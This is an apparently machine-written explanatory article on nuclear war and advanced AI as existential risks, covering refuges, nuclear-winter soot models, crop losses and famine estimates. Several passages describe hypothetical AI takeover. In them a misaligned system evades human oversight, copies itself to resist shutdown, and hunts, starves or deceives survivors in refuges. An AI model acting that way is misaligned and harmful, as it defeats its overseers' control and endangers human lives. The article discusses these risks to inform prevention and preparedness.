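# Nuclear war and advanced AI as existential risks: the case for resilience and refuges

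## The two dangers and the idea of preparing to survive them

Nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are two of the dangers that researchers most often say could kill much or all of humanity. Most work on both aims at prevention, through treaties and deterrence for nuclear weapons and through technical research and regulation for AI. A smaller group of researchers studies what would happen if prevention failed, including how to grow food under a darkened sky, how long people could live in a shelter, which countries could keep going without imports, and whether anyone could do anything about an AI system that nobody controls. How much such preparations would help depends on what is killing people. A year's supply of grain could feed a town through a failed harvest, but it would not protect the town from an AI system that seized or destroyed the grain.

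### What the terms mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished such risks from disasters that humanity could endure, such as a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years. Either might wipe out particular peoples, but humanity could eventually recover. By contrast, an AI takeover, in which AI systems hold decisive power over humanity, could be existential even if nobody died, provided it permanently ruined humanity's prospects.

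A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of people or breaks essential systems worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. Researchers have not agreed on how large the share must be. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the field, cites one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* has defined existential risk as only the potential for human extinction, so a permanent takeover that spared people's lives would not qualify. The statute lists nuclear war and emerging technologies among the threats it covers, and it requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on them every ten years.

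A disaster can kill billions and still not be existential. In *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) describe a war between the United States and Russia after which soot from burning cities ruins harvests and about 6 billion people starve. The world has more than 8 billion people, so some 2 billion would be left. Whether they could recover is a separate question.

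The AI case is less clear-cut. Suppose an AI system, or people using one, disabled power grids and water systems on several continents. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer from September 2026, includes a crippling attack on infrastructure among its scenarios. Infrastructure loss, meaning the long failure of electricity, communications or industry over a large part of the world, could also kill on an enormous scale, since cities depend on pumps and lorries for their water and food. Villages that farm by hand would probably survive, and they could rebuild if the attack ended there, but nobody could assume that it would while a hostile system was still running.

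Collapse means that some people survive but lose large-scale government, trade and industry. The 2 billion survivors of a nuclear famine might avoid collapse if the countries that could still grow food kept their governments working. A collapse is existential only if society never recovers. Resilience is a society's ability to keep vital functions going through a severe disruption and to recover afterwards, as when a country that has lost its fuel imports still gets food to its cities.

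A shelter protects people from immediate harm, such as blast or fallout (the radioactive dust that settles after a nuclear explosion), for days to months. A cellar with thick walls and two weeks of water is one example. A refuge is meant to keep a group alive through a global catastrophe and to help humanity recover. A remote island with its own farms, seed stocks and workshops could serve as one. Writers often don't distinguish between the two. EA Forum's *Refuges*, a reference page on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives "bunkers" and "shelters" as other names for refuges. The distinction matters because a shelter can protect people for a month and still leave them with nothing to eat when they come out.

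### Warheads and AI systems in late 2026

Nine states held an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The nine are the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Their armed forces had about 9,745 of these warheads available for potential use, of which 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Russia and the United States own almost 86 per cent of all warheads. China, with about 620, is expanding its force.

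These numbers are far below the 1980s peak of more than 70,000 reported in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by roughly 130 during 2025.

No treaty now limits the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest. New START, the last agreement that did, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads, as CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* recounts. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Russia had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year and received no formal American answer. Russia's foreign minister then said that his country would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did, though either government could abandon them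 at any time. The treaty's end also deprived outsiders of a source of official data, so estimates of deployed warheads now rely more on inference.

On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen, reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the outcome "useful but woefully insufficient" and notes that the same three powers, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. The association campaigns for arms control, but the record it cites is hard to dispute.

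AI systems change much faster than nuclear arsenals do. The leading ones now work as agents, carrying out long series of steps on a computer with little supervision once given a goal. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Axios in September that models were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities". But the gravest fears about AI concern systems that, unlike nuclear warheads, nobody has built yet. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Agents have already acted autonomously and maliciously in a few recent incidents, though none came near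 that threshold.

### Why people discuss them together

The pairing of AI with nuclear war owes much to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Fortune (2023) reported that more than 300 people had signed it, including Sam Altman and two of the most prominent scientists in the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

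The comparison between AI and nuclear war was about political effort. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, argued that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should now work as hard to reduce the risk from AI. The lapse of New START has weakened that precedent, although nuclear arsenals have been cut deeply since the 1980s. The statement did not address how either danger would kill people, and listing them together as priorities does not imply that the same preparations would work against both.

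Experts also rank the two dangers differently depending on whether they are comparing likelihood or severity. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, told people to regard any probability of AI doom as a wild guess, but called it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". AI tends to rank higher on severity. ÓhÉigeartaigh finds that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, while loss of control over a very capable AI system is the AI scenario most directly linked to human extinction. Many leading AI researchers consider that outcome highly unlikely.

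For someone planning to survive, the more important difference is what happens after the disaster begins. People decide to use nuclear weapons, but the fire, fallout and cold that follow are physical processes that do not adapt to what survivors do. Scientists dispute how much soot a war would produce, but if a cold-tolerant crop grows in the new climate, the climate will not shift in response. An enemy might deliberately bomb food stores or shelters during the war. That threat fades as the fighting stops, though the cold can last for years afterwards.

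A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, might adapt to what its victims do. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review describes how a highly capable system could treat human oversight as an obstacle to get around, and how it could cause extinction through indifference, for instance by altering the Earth's environment on a large scale for some other purpose. If people in a refuge threatened its plans, such a system might search for them, cut off their supplies or trick them into coming out. Planners cannot test a refuge against such a system the way engineers test a wall against blast.

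AI could also cause a disaster by helping people fight wars or by speeding up dangerous biological research. The resulting war or epidemic would resemble other wars and epidemics, so ordinary shelters, medicines and food stocks might help a good deal.

The two dangers are also directly connected. Some nuclear command and communication systems already use AI, which Kristensen and Korda assume is mainly for support tasks such as maintenance and training. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three countries were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals.

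### From civil defence to refuges and emergency food

During the Cold War, governments began planning for people to survive a nuclear war, under the name of civil defence. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for money to find, mark and stock fallout shelters in existing buildings. Switzerland went further and from 1963 required builders to include shelters in new housing. The American public shelters held supplies for about two weeks. By then, radiation from fallout would have dropped enough in many places for people to go outside, where planners assumed the countryside would still be functioning.

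Robock and colleagues quote a 1958 memo to President Dwight D. Eisenhower in which an adviser, Robert Cutler, called the effects of a large nuclear exchange "quite incalculable" and noted that no one knew what it would do to the weather or to crops. Until the mid-1970s, scientists mostly studied radioactive fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer. In the early 1980s, Soviet and American researchers worked out that soot from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, and cause years of darkness and cold, known as a nuclear winter.

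That discovery meant that people would face years of famine after a nuclear war, even in countries where no bomb had fallen. Two weeks of biscuits and water in a basement would not be enough. In politics, the discovery was first used to help prevent nuclear war. Robock and colleagues credit it with helping to move Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan towards deep cuts in their arsenals. Official planners have been slower to take it into account. A 2024 report from the US National Academies found that the Pentagon's models of nuclear war still covered blast and some fallout but left out effects on the climate.

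Academic work on refuges took shape from 2007, when Jason Matheny argued in the journal *Risk Analysis* that even small reductions in extinction risk could justify their cost, and discussed refuges as one way to achieve them. The economist Robin Hanson followed in 2008 with a chapter on social collapse and extinction. In 2015 the journal *Futures* published a paper by Nick Beckstead on how much refuges could help recovery and another by Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra on isolating them. Later authors looked at submarines, then at islands, and in 2020 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked whole island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics.

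Research on resilient food aims to keep billions of people alive, whereas a refuge is meant to save a few hundred or a few thousand who could start again. Resilient food is food that can be produced at scale when normal farming fails, such as seaweed, relocated crops or protein grown in tanks. Denkenberger and the engineer Joshua Pearce published a book on the subject, *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, in 2014. Denkenberger went on to co-found ALLFED, a research organisation devoted to the problem.

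AI hardly figures in this history. The titles on the forum's list refer to nuclear winter, pandemics and biological weapons, but none refers to AI. Survival planning developed around hazards that do not make plans. Because AI might, the methods need to be re-examined before anyone applies them to it.

### Three points at which a disaster can stop

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg show where such preparation fits. To cause extinction, a disaster has to start, spread until it is global, and then either reach everyone or prevent the survivors from ever recovering. People can stop it at any of these stages.

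Prevention means stopping a catastrophe before it starts, and the right method depends on how it would start. A nuclear war could begin by accident, through a faulty warning system or human error, or it could grow out of a conflict that governments entered deliberately. Failsafe equipment helps prevent accidents, while diplomacy helps with deliberate conflicts. The paper suggests that advanced AI may be an "unseen" risk, one that a small group creates without knowing of the harm. That label is out of date because the heads of AI companies signed the 2023 statement on AI risk, so an AI disaster would now look more like an accident that its makers had foreseen and failed to avert. For accidents, the paper recommends failsafe designs and, in some cases, replacing a technology with a safer one.

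Response means stopping a disaster before it spreads. It fails when the damage is already vast before anyone can act, or grows faster than people can contain it. Leaders could still agree to a ceasefire after a single nuclear explosion, but a ceasefire would save much less once hundreds of cities had caught fire. With AI, response might mean shutting down a misaligned system while it still runs on a few known computers, since it would be far harder to stop once it had copied itself widely.

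Survival planning belongs mainly to the last of three layers of defence, the one that can still stop a disaster from killing everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this layer "resilience", which they define more narrowly than usual as humanity's ability to avoid extinction once a global catastrophe has happened. They observe that people live scattered across the planet, some spend months without outside contact, and some have several years of food in store. A few survivors might be able to rebuild. The researchers acknowledge that the boundaries between the layers are loose. Resilient food, for example, also belongs to the response layer, because it could limit deaths from a nuclear winter long before extinction was in question. They favour spending substantially on all three layers in most cases, because the layers' chances of failure multiply.

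Distance and isolation protect people well against a hazard that eventually ends, but they may only delay the harm from an AI system able to search the whole planet. ÓhÉigeartaigh warns that a nuclear war would severely damage the world's ability to respond to other threats, so if 2 billion people survived, they might have few means to contain an epidemic or a dangerous AI system.

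## How burning cities could darken and cool the planet

The estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could starve 6 billion people depends on how much soot from burning cities would reach the stratosphere, which scientists disagree about. Depending on the amount, anyone planning to survive such a war should expect either a regional disaster or ten years of weak sunlight worldwide.

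### From a warhead to a dark sky

How much burns depends first on the choice of targets, because a warhead can ignite homes, vehicles and fuel depots in a city, but there is little to burn around a missile silo in open country. Many military and industrial sites lie inside cities, so a government could burn cities without intending to. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, regard the number, power and targets of the weapons as the greatest uncertainty, and one that research cannot reduce.

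The flash of a nuclear explosion can set fire to things kilometres away. The blast wave that follows blows out some of the flames, but it also leaves smouldering debris and damage that start new fires. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review that the US Congress ordered, lists this interaction between blast and fire among the things scientists do not understand well. They also know little about how rubble burns compared with a standing building, or how much firefighters could do in a wrecked city.

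If enough fires merge, they can become a firestorm, in which a single column of hot rising air draws in wind from all sides. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, gives the usual conditions, based on the mass fires of the Second World War. At least 1.3 square kilometres must be burning, with half the buildings there alight at once, at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and wind slower than 3.6 metres per second. An atomic bomb on a city does not always start a firestorm. Hiroshima had one, as did Hamburg and Dresden after conventional bombing, but Nagasaki did not, probably because of its uneven terrain.

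A fire that is short of oxygen turns part of its fuel into soot, also known as black carbon, which absorbs sunlight very well. The height the soot reaches matters as much as the amount. In the troposphere, the layer of air where weather happens, rain washes soot out within days or weeks. No rain falls in the stratosphere, so soot can stay there for years. The stratosphere begins at about 11 kilometres over Hamburg but at 16 to 19 kilometres over India and Pakistan, so soot has to rise further there to reach it.

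Soot can keep rising after it leaves a fire. Sunlight warms the black particles, the particles warm the air around them, and the warm air rises, carrying the soot with it. In August 2017, smoke from a forest fire in British Columbia rose from about 12 kilometres to more than 20 within a few weeks, even though only a few per cent of it was black carbon. Through this self-lofting, soot from a burning city that reaches only the upper troposphere may still rise into the stratosphere, if rain does not remove it first.

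Once the soot has spread around the world, less sunlight reaches the ground. Land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly. Colder seas give off less water vapour, so less rain falls. The soot also heats the stratosphere, which destroys ozone and lets more ultraviolet light through. Over several years the particles stick together, grow heavier and fall out. The cold outlasts them, because the oceans take years to warm again and the extra sea ice reflects sunlight.

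### Calculating the soot

Researchers count soot from a nuclear war in teragrams (Tg). One teragram is a million metric tons. The amount that reaches the stratosphere is the product of five factors:

*soot lifted = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned × share of the soot that rises high enough*

Researchers have most often modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's cities. If each bomb burns 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, the fires cover 1,300 square kilometres. At 200 kilograms of fuel per square metre, that area holds 260 million tons of fuel. If 80 per cent of it burns, and 3 per cent of the burned weight turns into soot, the fires produce about 6.2 Tg (million tons) of soot. Rain removes a fifth of the soot as it rises, leaving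 5 Tg. The fuel and soot figures here are illustrative round numbers, but 5 Tg is the standard amount in simulations of this war, and a one-fifth loss to rain is the standard assumption behind it.

If the cities held 80 kilograms of fuel per square metre instead of 200, which is still twice the firestorm threshold, and 20 per cent of the soot rose high enough instead of 80, the result would fall to 0.5 Tg of soot. Modellers have found that 5 Tg would cool the world by about 1.25 °C. If the cooling shrank in proportion to the soot, 0.5 Tg would cool it by just over 0.1 °C, which could easily be hidden by normal variation from year to year.

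The amount of soot a larger war would produce is also uncertain. In 1990, some of the scientists who had first described nuclear winter estimated that a full-scale war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact would produce 20 to 290 Tg, according to *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025).

### What the climate models show

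Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first climate simulation of nuclear winter in *Science* in 1983. They calculated that after a war of several thousand megatons, land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column of air, so it could not represent winds or the warmth that oceans give back to the land. In the three-dimensional models that soon followed, the freezing was less extreme, but the continents still cooled severely. In 1985, one of these models showed that sunlight could lift smoke out of the troposphere before rain removed it, so the darkness was expected to last much longer.

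Interest faded when the Cold War ended but revived in 2007, when Alan Robock of Rutgers University and his colleagues simulated two wars with ModelE, a NASA climate model that included the oceans. In the first, between India and Pakistan, 5 Tg of soot cooled the world by about 1.25 °C for several years, and the world was still about half a degree cooler after a decade. In the second, between the United States and Russia, 150 Tg of soot reached the upper atmosphere and caused a nuclear winter, with summer temperatures below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

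Coupe and colleagues repeated the 150 Tg case in 2019 with a more detailed model, WACCM4, which extends higher into the atmosphere and simulates soot particles clumping together. In their simulation, the soot was released over the two countries during one week in May. It reached the Southern Hemisphere after two weeks, and some of it rose to about 80 kilometres. For the first six months, the ground received only 30 to 40 per cent of its normal sunlight. A year after the war, the average global temperature had fallen by 9.5 °C. Sunlight returned to normal after about ten years, but the world stayed 0.5 to 1 °C colder than before the war for up to 15 years.

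The particles in WACCM4 grew to more than ten times the size assumed in the older ModelE, so they fell out of the atmosphere sooner. After ten years less than 2 Tg remained, compared with 19 Tg in ModelE. But the cooling in the early years was no milder, because the larger particles also blocked more light. Two quite different models therefore predict very similar effects from 150 Tg of soot.

The modellers put 150 Tg into both models at the start, so the results don't show whether a war would produce that much. The figure comes from assuming that 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit urban areas. That is more warheads than all the nuclear states together have deployed, so some would have to come out of storage, although the average warhead is more powerful than 100 kilotons. The National Academies committee thought it more likely that a country would use about half its stockpile, and the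 committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. The 150 Tg case is best treated as a worst case.

Few researchers have studied soot loads between 5 and 150 Tg. Cheung and colleagues simulated 12 to 24 Tg with a Canadian climate model that nobody had used for nuclear war before. Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 Tg put more than two and a half times as much into the upper layers, where it lasts longest, because a thicker cloud heats itself more and rises further. In years 6 to 15 after the war, the simulated world was about 0.2 °C colder with 12 Tg and 0.6 °C colder with 24 Tg. Oddly, after a January war with 12 Tg of soot, the first northern summer was about 0.4 °C warmer than normal, partly because the heated air above radiated warmth back to the ground. The model represents the stratosphere coarsely, so other groups need to check this result. If it holds up, a mild first summer would not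 mean that the danger had passed.

*Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (2026), by Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues, simulated a war at the Ukraine-Russia border that put 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere above the region. It used the UK Earth System Model, which was developed independently of the American models. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C on average in the first year, while Russia cooled by about 5 °C and the United States by about 4 °C. The disruption lasted about six years, according to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*.

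It is less clear that a war there could produce so much soot. The supplement to *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* estimates that the border region, home to about 30 million people, holds 210 to 450 million tons of burnable material. At the soot and lifting rates in the worked example above, about 208 million tons would have to burn to put 5 Tg of soot in the stratosphere. That is nearly all of the low estimate and roughly half of the high one. But a hundred fires the size of Hiroshima's would cover only about 0.2 per cent of the region. The simulation is good evidence of what 5 Tg would do at that latitude, but much weaker evidence that bombs along a front line would produce that much soot.

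### Whether modern cities would burn fiercely enough

The main challenge to these results came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues simulated the fires in the standard scenario of a war between India and Pakistan, instead of assuming a quantity of soot. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below the usual figure, but most of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain soon removed it. Any significant effect on global temperature ended within five years and was much smaller than in earlier studies, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

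The Los Alamos team also simulated 5 Tg of soot placed in the upper troposphere, as earlier modellers had done, and found about the same cooling. The two sides therefore agree on the cooling that soot at that height would cause, but disagree about how much soot the fires would send there.

Robock and two colleagues replied in 2019 that Los Alamos had simulated the wrong kind of fire. Los Alamos was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a nuclear target, so its researchers used a suburb of Atlanta, Georgia. Robock's group calculated that the target area held 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre and the whole simulated area 0.91, both well below the firestorm threshold of 4. Each of the 100 South Asian urban areas in the earlier studies had more than ten times as much fuel as the suburb. The simulation also covered only 40 minutes, whereas the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours.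 It used dry air, which left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses in a rising plume, pushing the smoke higher.

In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and colleagues conceded that their earlier simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities. Most buildings there are concrete, and blast would turn many of them into rubble, which burns poorly. They ran two new simulations with more fuel. Raising it from 1 to 4 grams per square centimetre roughly doubled the soot, and raising it to 72 grams increased the soot only about sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. They defended the short run time by arguing that paper and other light materials burn first and send the most soot high into the air, while furniture and heavier fuels might smoulder for hours but with a weaker plume. They also said they had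 deliberately overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100 by assuming that all the fuel turned into soot.

The Rutgers group was right about the original simulation. A thinly built suburb cannot show what would happen in central Karachi or Mumbai, and a model that has never produced a firestorm is a poor guide to whether one would form. The new high-fuel runs address part of that objection, but not the point about dry air, on which the Los Alamos group agreed more research was needed. In 2022 Tarshish and Romps concluded in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere* that dry simulations should not be used to study how high such plumes rise, which counts against the Los Alamos result.

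The Los Alamos researchers have the better case on buildings. The high soot estimates rely on fuel figures that other researchers derived from population density and data on richer countries, then halved for South Asia. Hiroshima's buildings were largely wooden, and nobody has shown that a modern concrete district would burn the same way. Hess calls for on-site surveys of cladding, insulation and contents, and for tests of whether modern materials burn at all.

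A third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that either side could be right, depending on how much fuel burned. Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, simulated the plumes from individual fires and fed the results into a global model. When the fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, rain cleared the soot quickly and the world did not cool. With 16 grams, in a hundred simultaneous fires resembling historical firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface, by 1 to 1.5 °C according to ZME Science. The dimming lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in previous simulations. Wagman and colleagues adopted the usual figure of 5 Tg of soot instead of independently estimating how much the fires would make, so their work mainly tests how high soot would rise.

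Ross (2025) argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university scientists have long tended to warn of severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have played it down. Ross contends that the laboratories have an interest in keeping threats to strike first credible, and such threats are less believable if an attack would wreck the attacker's own climate. But Livermore is a weapons laboratory, and its model still produced global cooling when enough fuel burned. Robock and his colleagues, meanwhile, openly campaign for disarmament. Motives may explain which assumptions each group finds natural, but they are not evidence of how much of a city would burn.

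Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, points out that outsiders cannot repeat the Los Alamos calculations because the laboratory's code and data are not easily available. Jehn also finds that much of the research on the other side of the debate comes from a small group of people and relies on the same few climate datasets.

The debate has mostly concerned a war in South Asia with a hundred small bombs, so it is less informative about a war with thousands of larger ones. Hess reports Reisner's estimate that significant climate change would require attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in a region. A war between the United States and Russia could exceed that threshold, though Reisner's later simulations of 100-kiloton explosions over Los Angeles and Chicago did not produce firestorms either. Planners cannot rule out a severe nuclear winter on this evidence, but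 they also cannot be certain that every nuclear war would cause one.

### The 2025 National Academies review and the UN panel

The National Academies published their review in June 2025. Their committee set out four scenarios for others to model, involving 2,000 warheads, 400 warheads, 150 warheads and a single explosion. It ran no simulations and did not estimate how much cooling any scenario would cause. According to Ross, the committee also largely avoided saying which side's studies were more credible.

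In its concluding chapter, the National Academies committee judged knowledge of the climate system to be relatively robust, but it found much greater uncertainty about fires and their emissions, including how much fuel cities contain, how fire spreads through damaged streets and how much soot results. How leaders would fight a war and how societies would cope afterwards are also hard to predict because they depend on human behaviour. Uncertainty accumulates at each step, so even an excellent climate model produces uncertain results when its soot estimate is uncertain.

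Robock and colleagues conclude from the review that there is no longer any question that nuclear war could severely damage the environment. That is a fair statement about what is possible. But the committee did not say how probable a nuclear winter would be after any particular war, and its findings on fire give no basis for a confident number.

The review left out radioactive fallout because Congress had excluded it from the task. Its account of the harm is therefore incomplete, particularly for people near or downwind of the explosions.

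To narrow the uncertainty, the committee recommended that several research groups run the same cases on different models and compare the results, as climate scientists routinely do for global warming. It also called for better maps of the fuel in cities and asked the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos and Livermore, to coordinate that work. Money may be an obstacle, since Robock and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the key US federal agencies had no funding available for studying these questions.

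The United Nations has begun its first study of the subject since 1988. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted to set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to publish its findings in 2027. The panel is examining physical and social effects at local, regional and planetary scales, including those on climate, ecosystems, farming, public health and the world economy. Unlike the American review, it is also covering radiation. In a submission to the panel in February 2026, Jehn listed the flammability of modern cities among the major unresolved questions, with estimates ranging from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed".

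## How lost harvests could become famine, and who would survive

The explosions of a nuclear war would kill people within minutes or weeks, but the failed harvests that followed could kill people for years. Since the 1980s, most estimates have put deaths from hunger far above deaths from the explosions.

### Deaths from blast, heat and fallout

About half the energy of a nuclear explosion goes into the blast wave, according to *Effects of Nuclear War on Health and Health Services* (1987), a report by doctors and physicists for the World Health Organization (WHO). The human body can withstand a good deal of pressure, so most blast deaths come from collapsing buildings, flying debris and winds that throw people against walls. Seven kilometres from a one-megaton explosion, the wind would still blow at 260 kilometres an hour. Where fires merged, WHO expected them to kill three to four times as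 many people as the blast, including people in underground shelters.

Fallout depends on how high the bomb explodes. If the fireball touches the ground, it sucks up earth and debris, which fall as radioactive particles over the land downwind. The fireball of a one-megaton bomb touches the ground only if the bomb explodes below about 860 metres, but the blast does the most damage when it explodes at about 3,200 metres. An attacker therefore can't maximise both blast damage and local fallout with the same bomb.

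In 1977 the US Department of Defense estimated that a Soviet attack with several thousand warheads would kill 155 to 165 million of about 220 million Americans if every warhead exploded at ground level and nobody had taken civil defence measures. A year later another government agency estimated 122 million deaths from a similar attack in which only half the warheads exploded at ground level. Both estimates appear in *The Effects of Nuclear War*, Atomic Archive's excerpt from a 1979 congressional study. Burr (2023) describes a 1961 report in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that a full American attack would kill 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people.

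Those officials were counting the direct victims of an attack. By 1988, a United Nations panel of 11 experts had concluded that a nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, led a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, which Scientific American covered in *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*. Xia's team estimated that the 150 Tg war, with attacks on cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan and western Europe, would directly kill 360 million people. They estimated 27 million direct deaths for the standard 5 Tg war between India and Pakistan.

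### Why crops fail under a dim, cold sky

Plants need warmth to ripen as well as light to grow. Agronomists measure this warmth in degree-days, adding up how far each day's average temperature exceeds the minimum at which the crop develops. Suppose a maize variety needs 1,200 degree-days above 10 °C. In a season that averages 18 °C, it gains 8 a day and ripens in 150 days. At 16 °C, it gains only 6 a day and needs 200 days, and frost may kill it first. A northern farmer can therefore lose the whole crop to two degrees of cooling, while a tropical farmer whose fields never freeze may lose little.

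Weaker sunlight also slows photosynthesis, and less rain falls. Jägermeyr, Robock and colleagues (2020), in *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security*, estimated each effect separately for maize after a war between India and Pakistan that releases 5 Tg of soot. Cold alone would cut the world's maize harvest by 5.0 per cent, weaker sunlight by 3.7, changed rainfall by 2.5 and less heat radiation from the sky by 0.9. Together they would cut it by 12.1 per cent, the sum of the separate losses.

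Jägermeyr and colleagues based their main results on six crop models, each run on two sets of climate simulations. They applied each year of cooling to 29 years of real weather, from 1981 to 2009, so that one unusually good or bad season would not skew the results. They left out India and Pakistan, where the war would disrupt farming. Over the first five years of the simulations, production in the rest of the world fell by an average of 13 per cent for maize, 11 per cent for wheat, 17 per cent for soybeans and only 3 per cent for rice, most of which grows at low latitudes. Russia lost almost half its maize. In the fourth and worst year, production of the four crops together fell by 12 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent in 2012, the worst year since records began in 1961. The models gave similar results for maize but very different ones for wheat, with worst-year losses ranging from 3 to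 30 per cent.

Yuning Shi and colleagues at Penn State tested a wider range of wars in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (2025). They simulated maize at 38,572 locations under six amounts of soot. The annual harvest fell by 7 per cent with 5 Tg of soot and by 80 per cent with 150 Tg, and took 7 to 12 years to recover. For the smallest war, estimates of the maize loss differ by a factor of nearly two, depending on the crop model.

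Shi and colleagues also included plant damage from the extra ultraviolet light that would follow the loss of ozone. This damage could cut the maize harvest by up to a further 7 per cent, and would peak six to eight years after the war. *Simulating the unthinkable*, a Penn State news release by Mulhollem, adds the two losses to reach a worst case of 87 per cent. That total is probably too high for any single year, because the cold is deepest in the second and third years, years before the ultraviolet damage peaks. Farmers who switched to faster-ripening maize as temperatures changed could produce 10 per cent more than those who did not, provided they could get the seed.

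Until recently nobody had grown crops under these conditions to test the models. In *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) planted wheat, canola and potatoes in growth chambers set to the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. At the simulated tropical site, at 18 to 20 °C, wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60 per cent of today's world average, and canola and potato yields were about normal. At the simulated temperate site, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, while wheat in a brighter control chamber stayed upright. The researchers still gathered 0.6 to 2.8 tonnes per hectare of the collapsed wheat by hand, but a combine harvester would recover much less from a flattened field.

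The experiment was too small to give reliable yield estimates, with only three well-watered and three dry pots of wheat in the tropical chamber and single pots of canola and potato. But it revealed a way for crops to fail that no existing model includes, which suggests that the models overestimate how well temperate cereals would grow. The tropical results are more encouraging, and they bear on whether anyone would survive.

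### From lost calories to a count of the starving

A 12 per cent loss of grain would affect some countries much more than others. Jägermeyr and colleagues modelled world trade in maize and wheat, with each country first using its reserves, then cutting its exports and its own consumption. In the model, reserves fell from about 20 per cent of a year's use before the war to 11 per cent after one year and 0.4 per cent after four. By then the United States, Brazil and Argentina had lost less than 3 per cent of their own supply, because they kept grain they would have exported. Somalia, which depends on imports, had lost 92 per cent of its wheat. In 71 countries with a combined population of 1.3 billion, supplies of the two grains had fallen by more than a fifth.

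The widely repeated estimate of 5 billion deaths comes from a study by Xia's team. Jägermeyr and colleagues did not estimate how many people would die.

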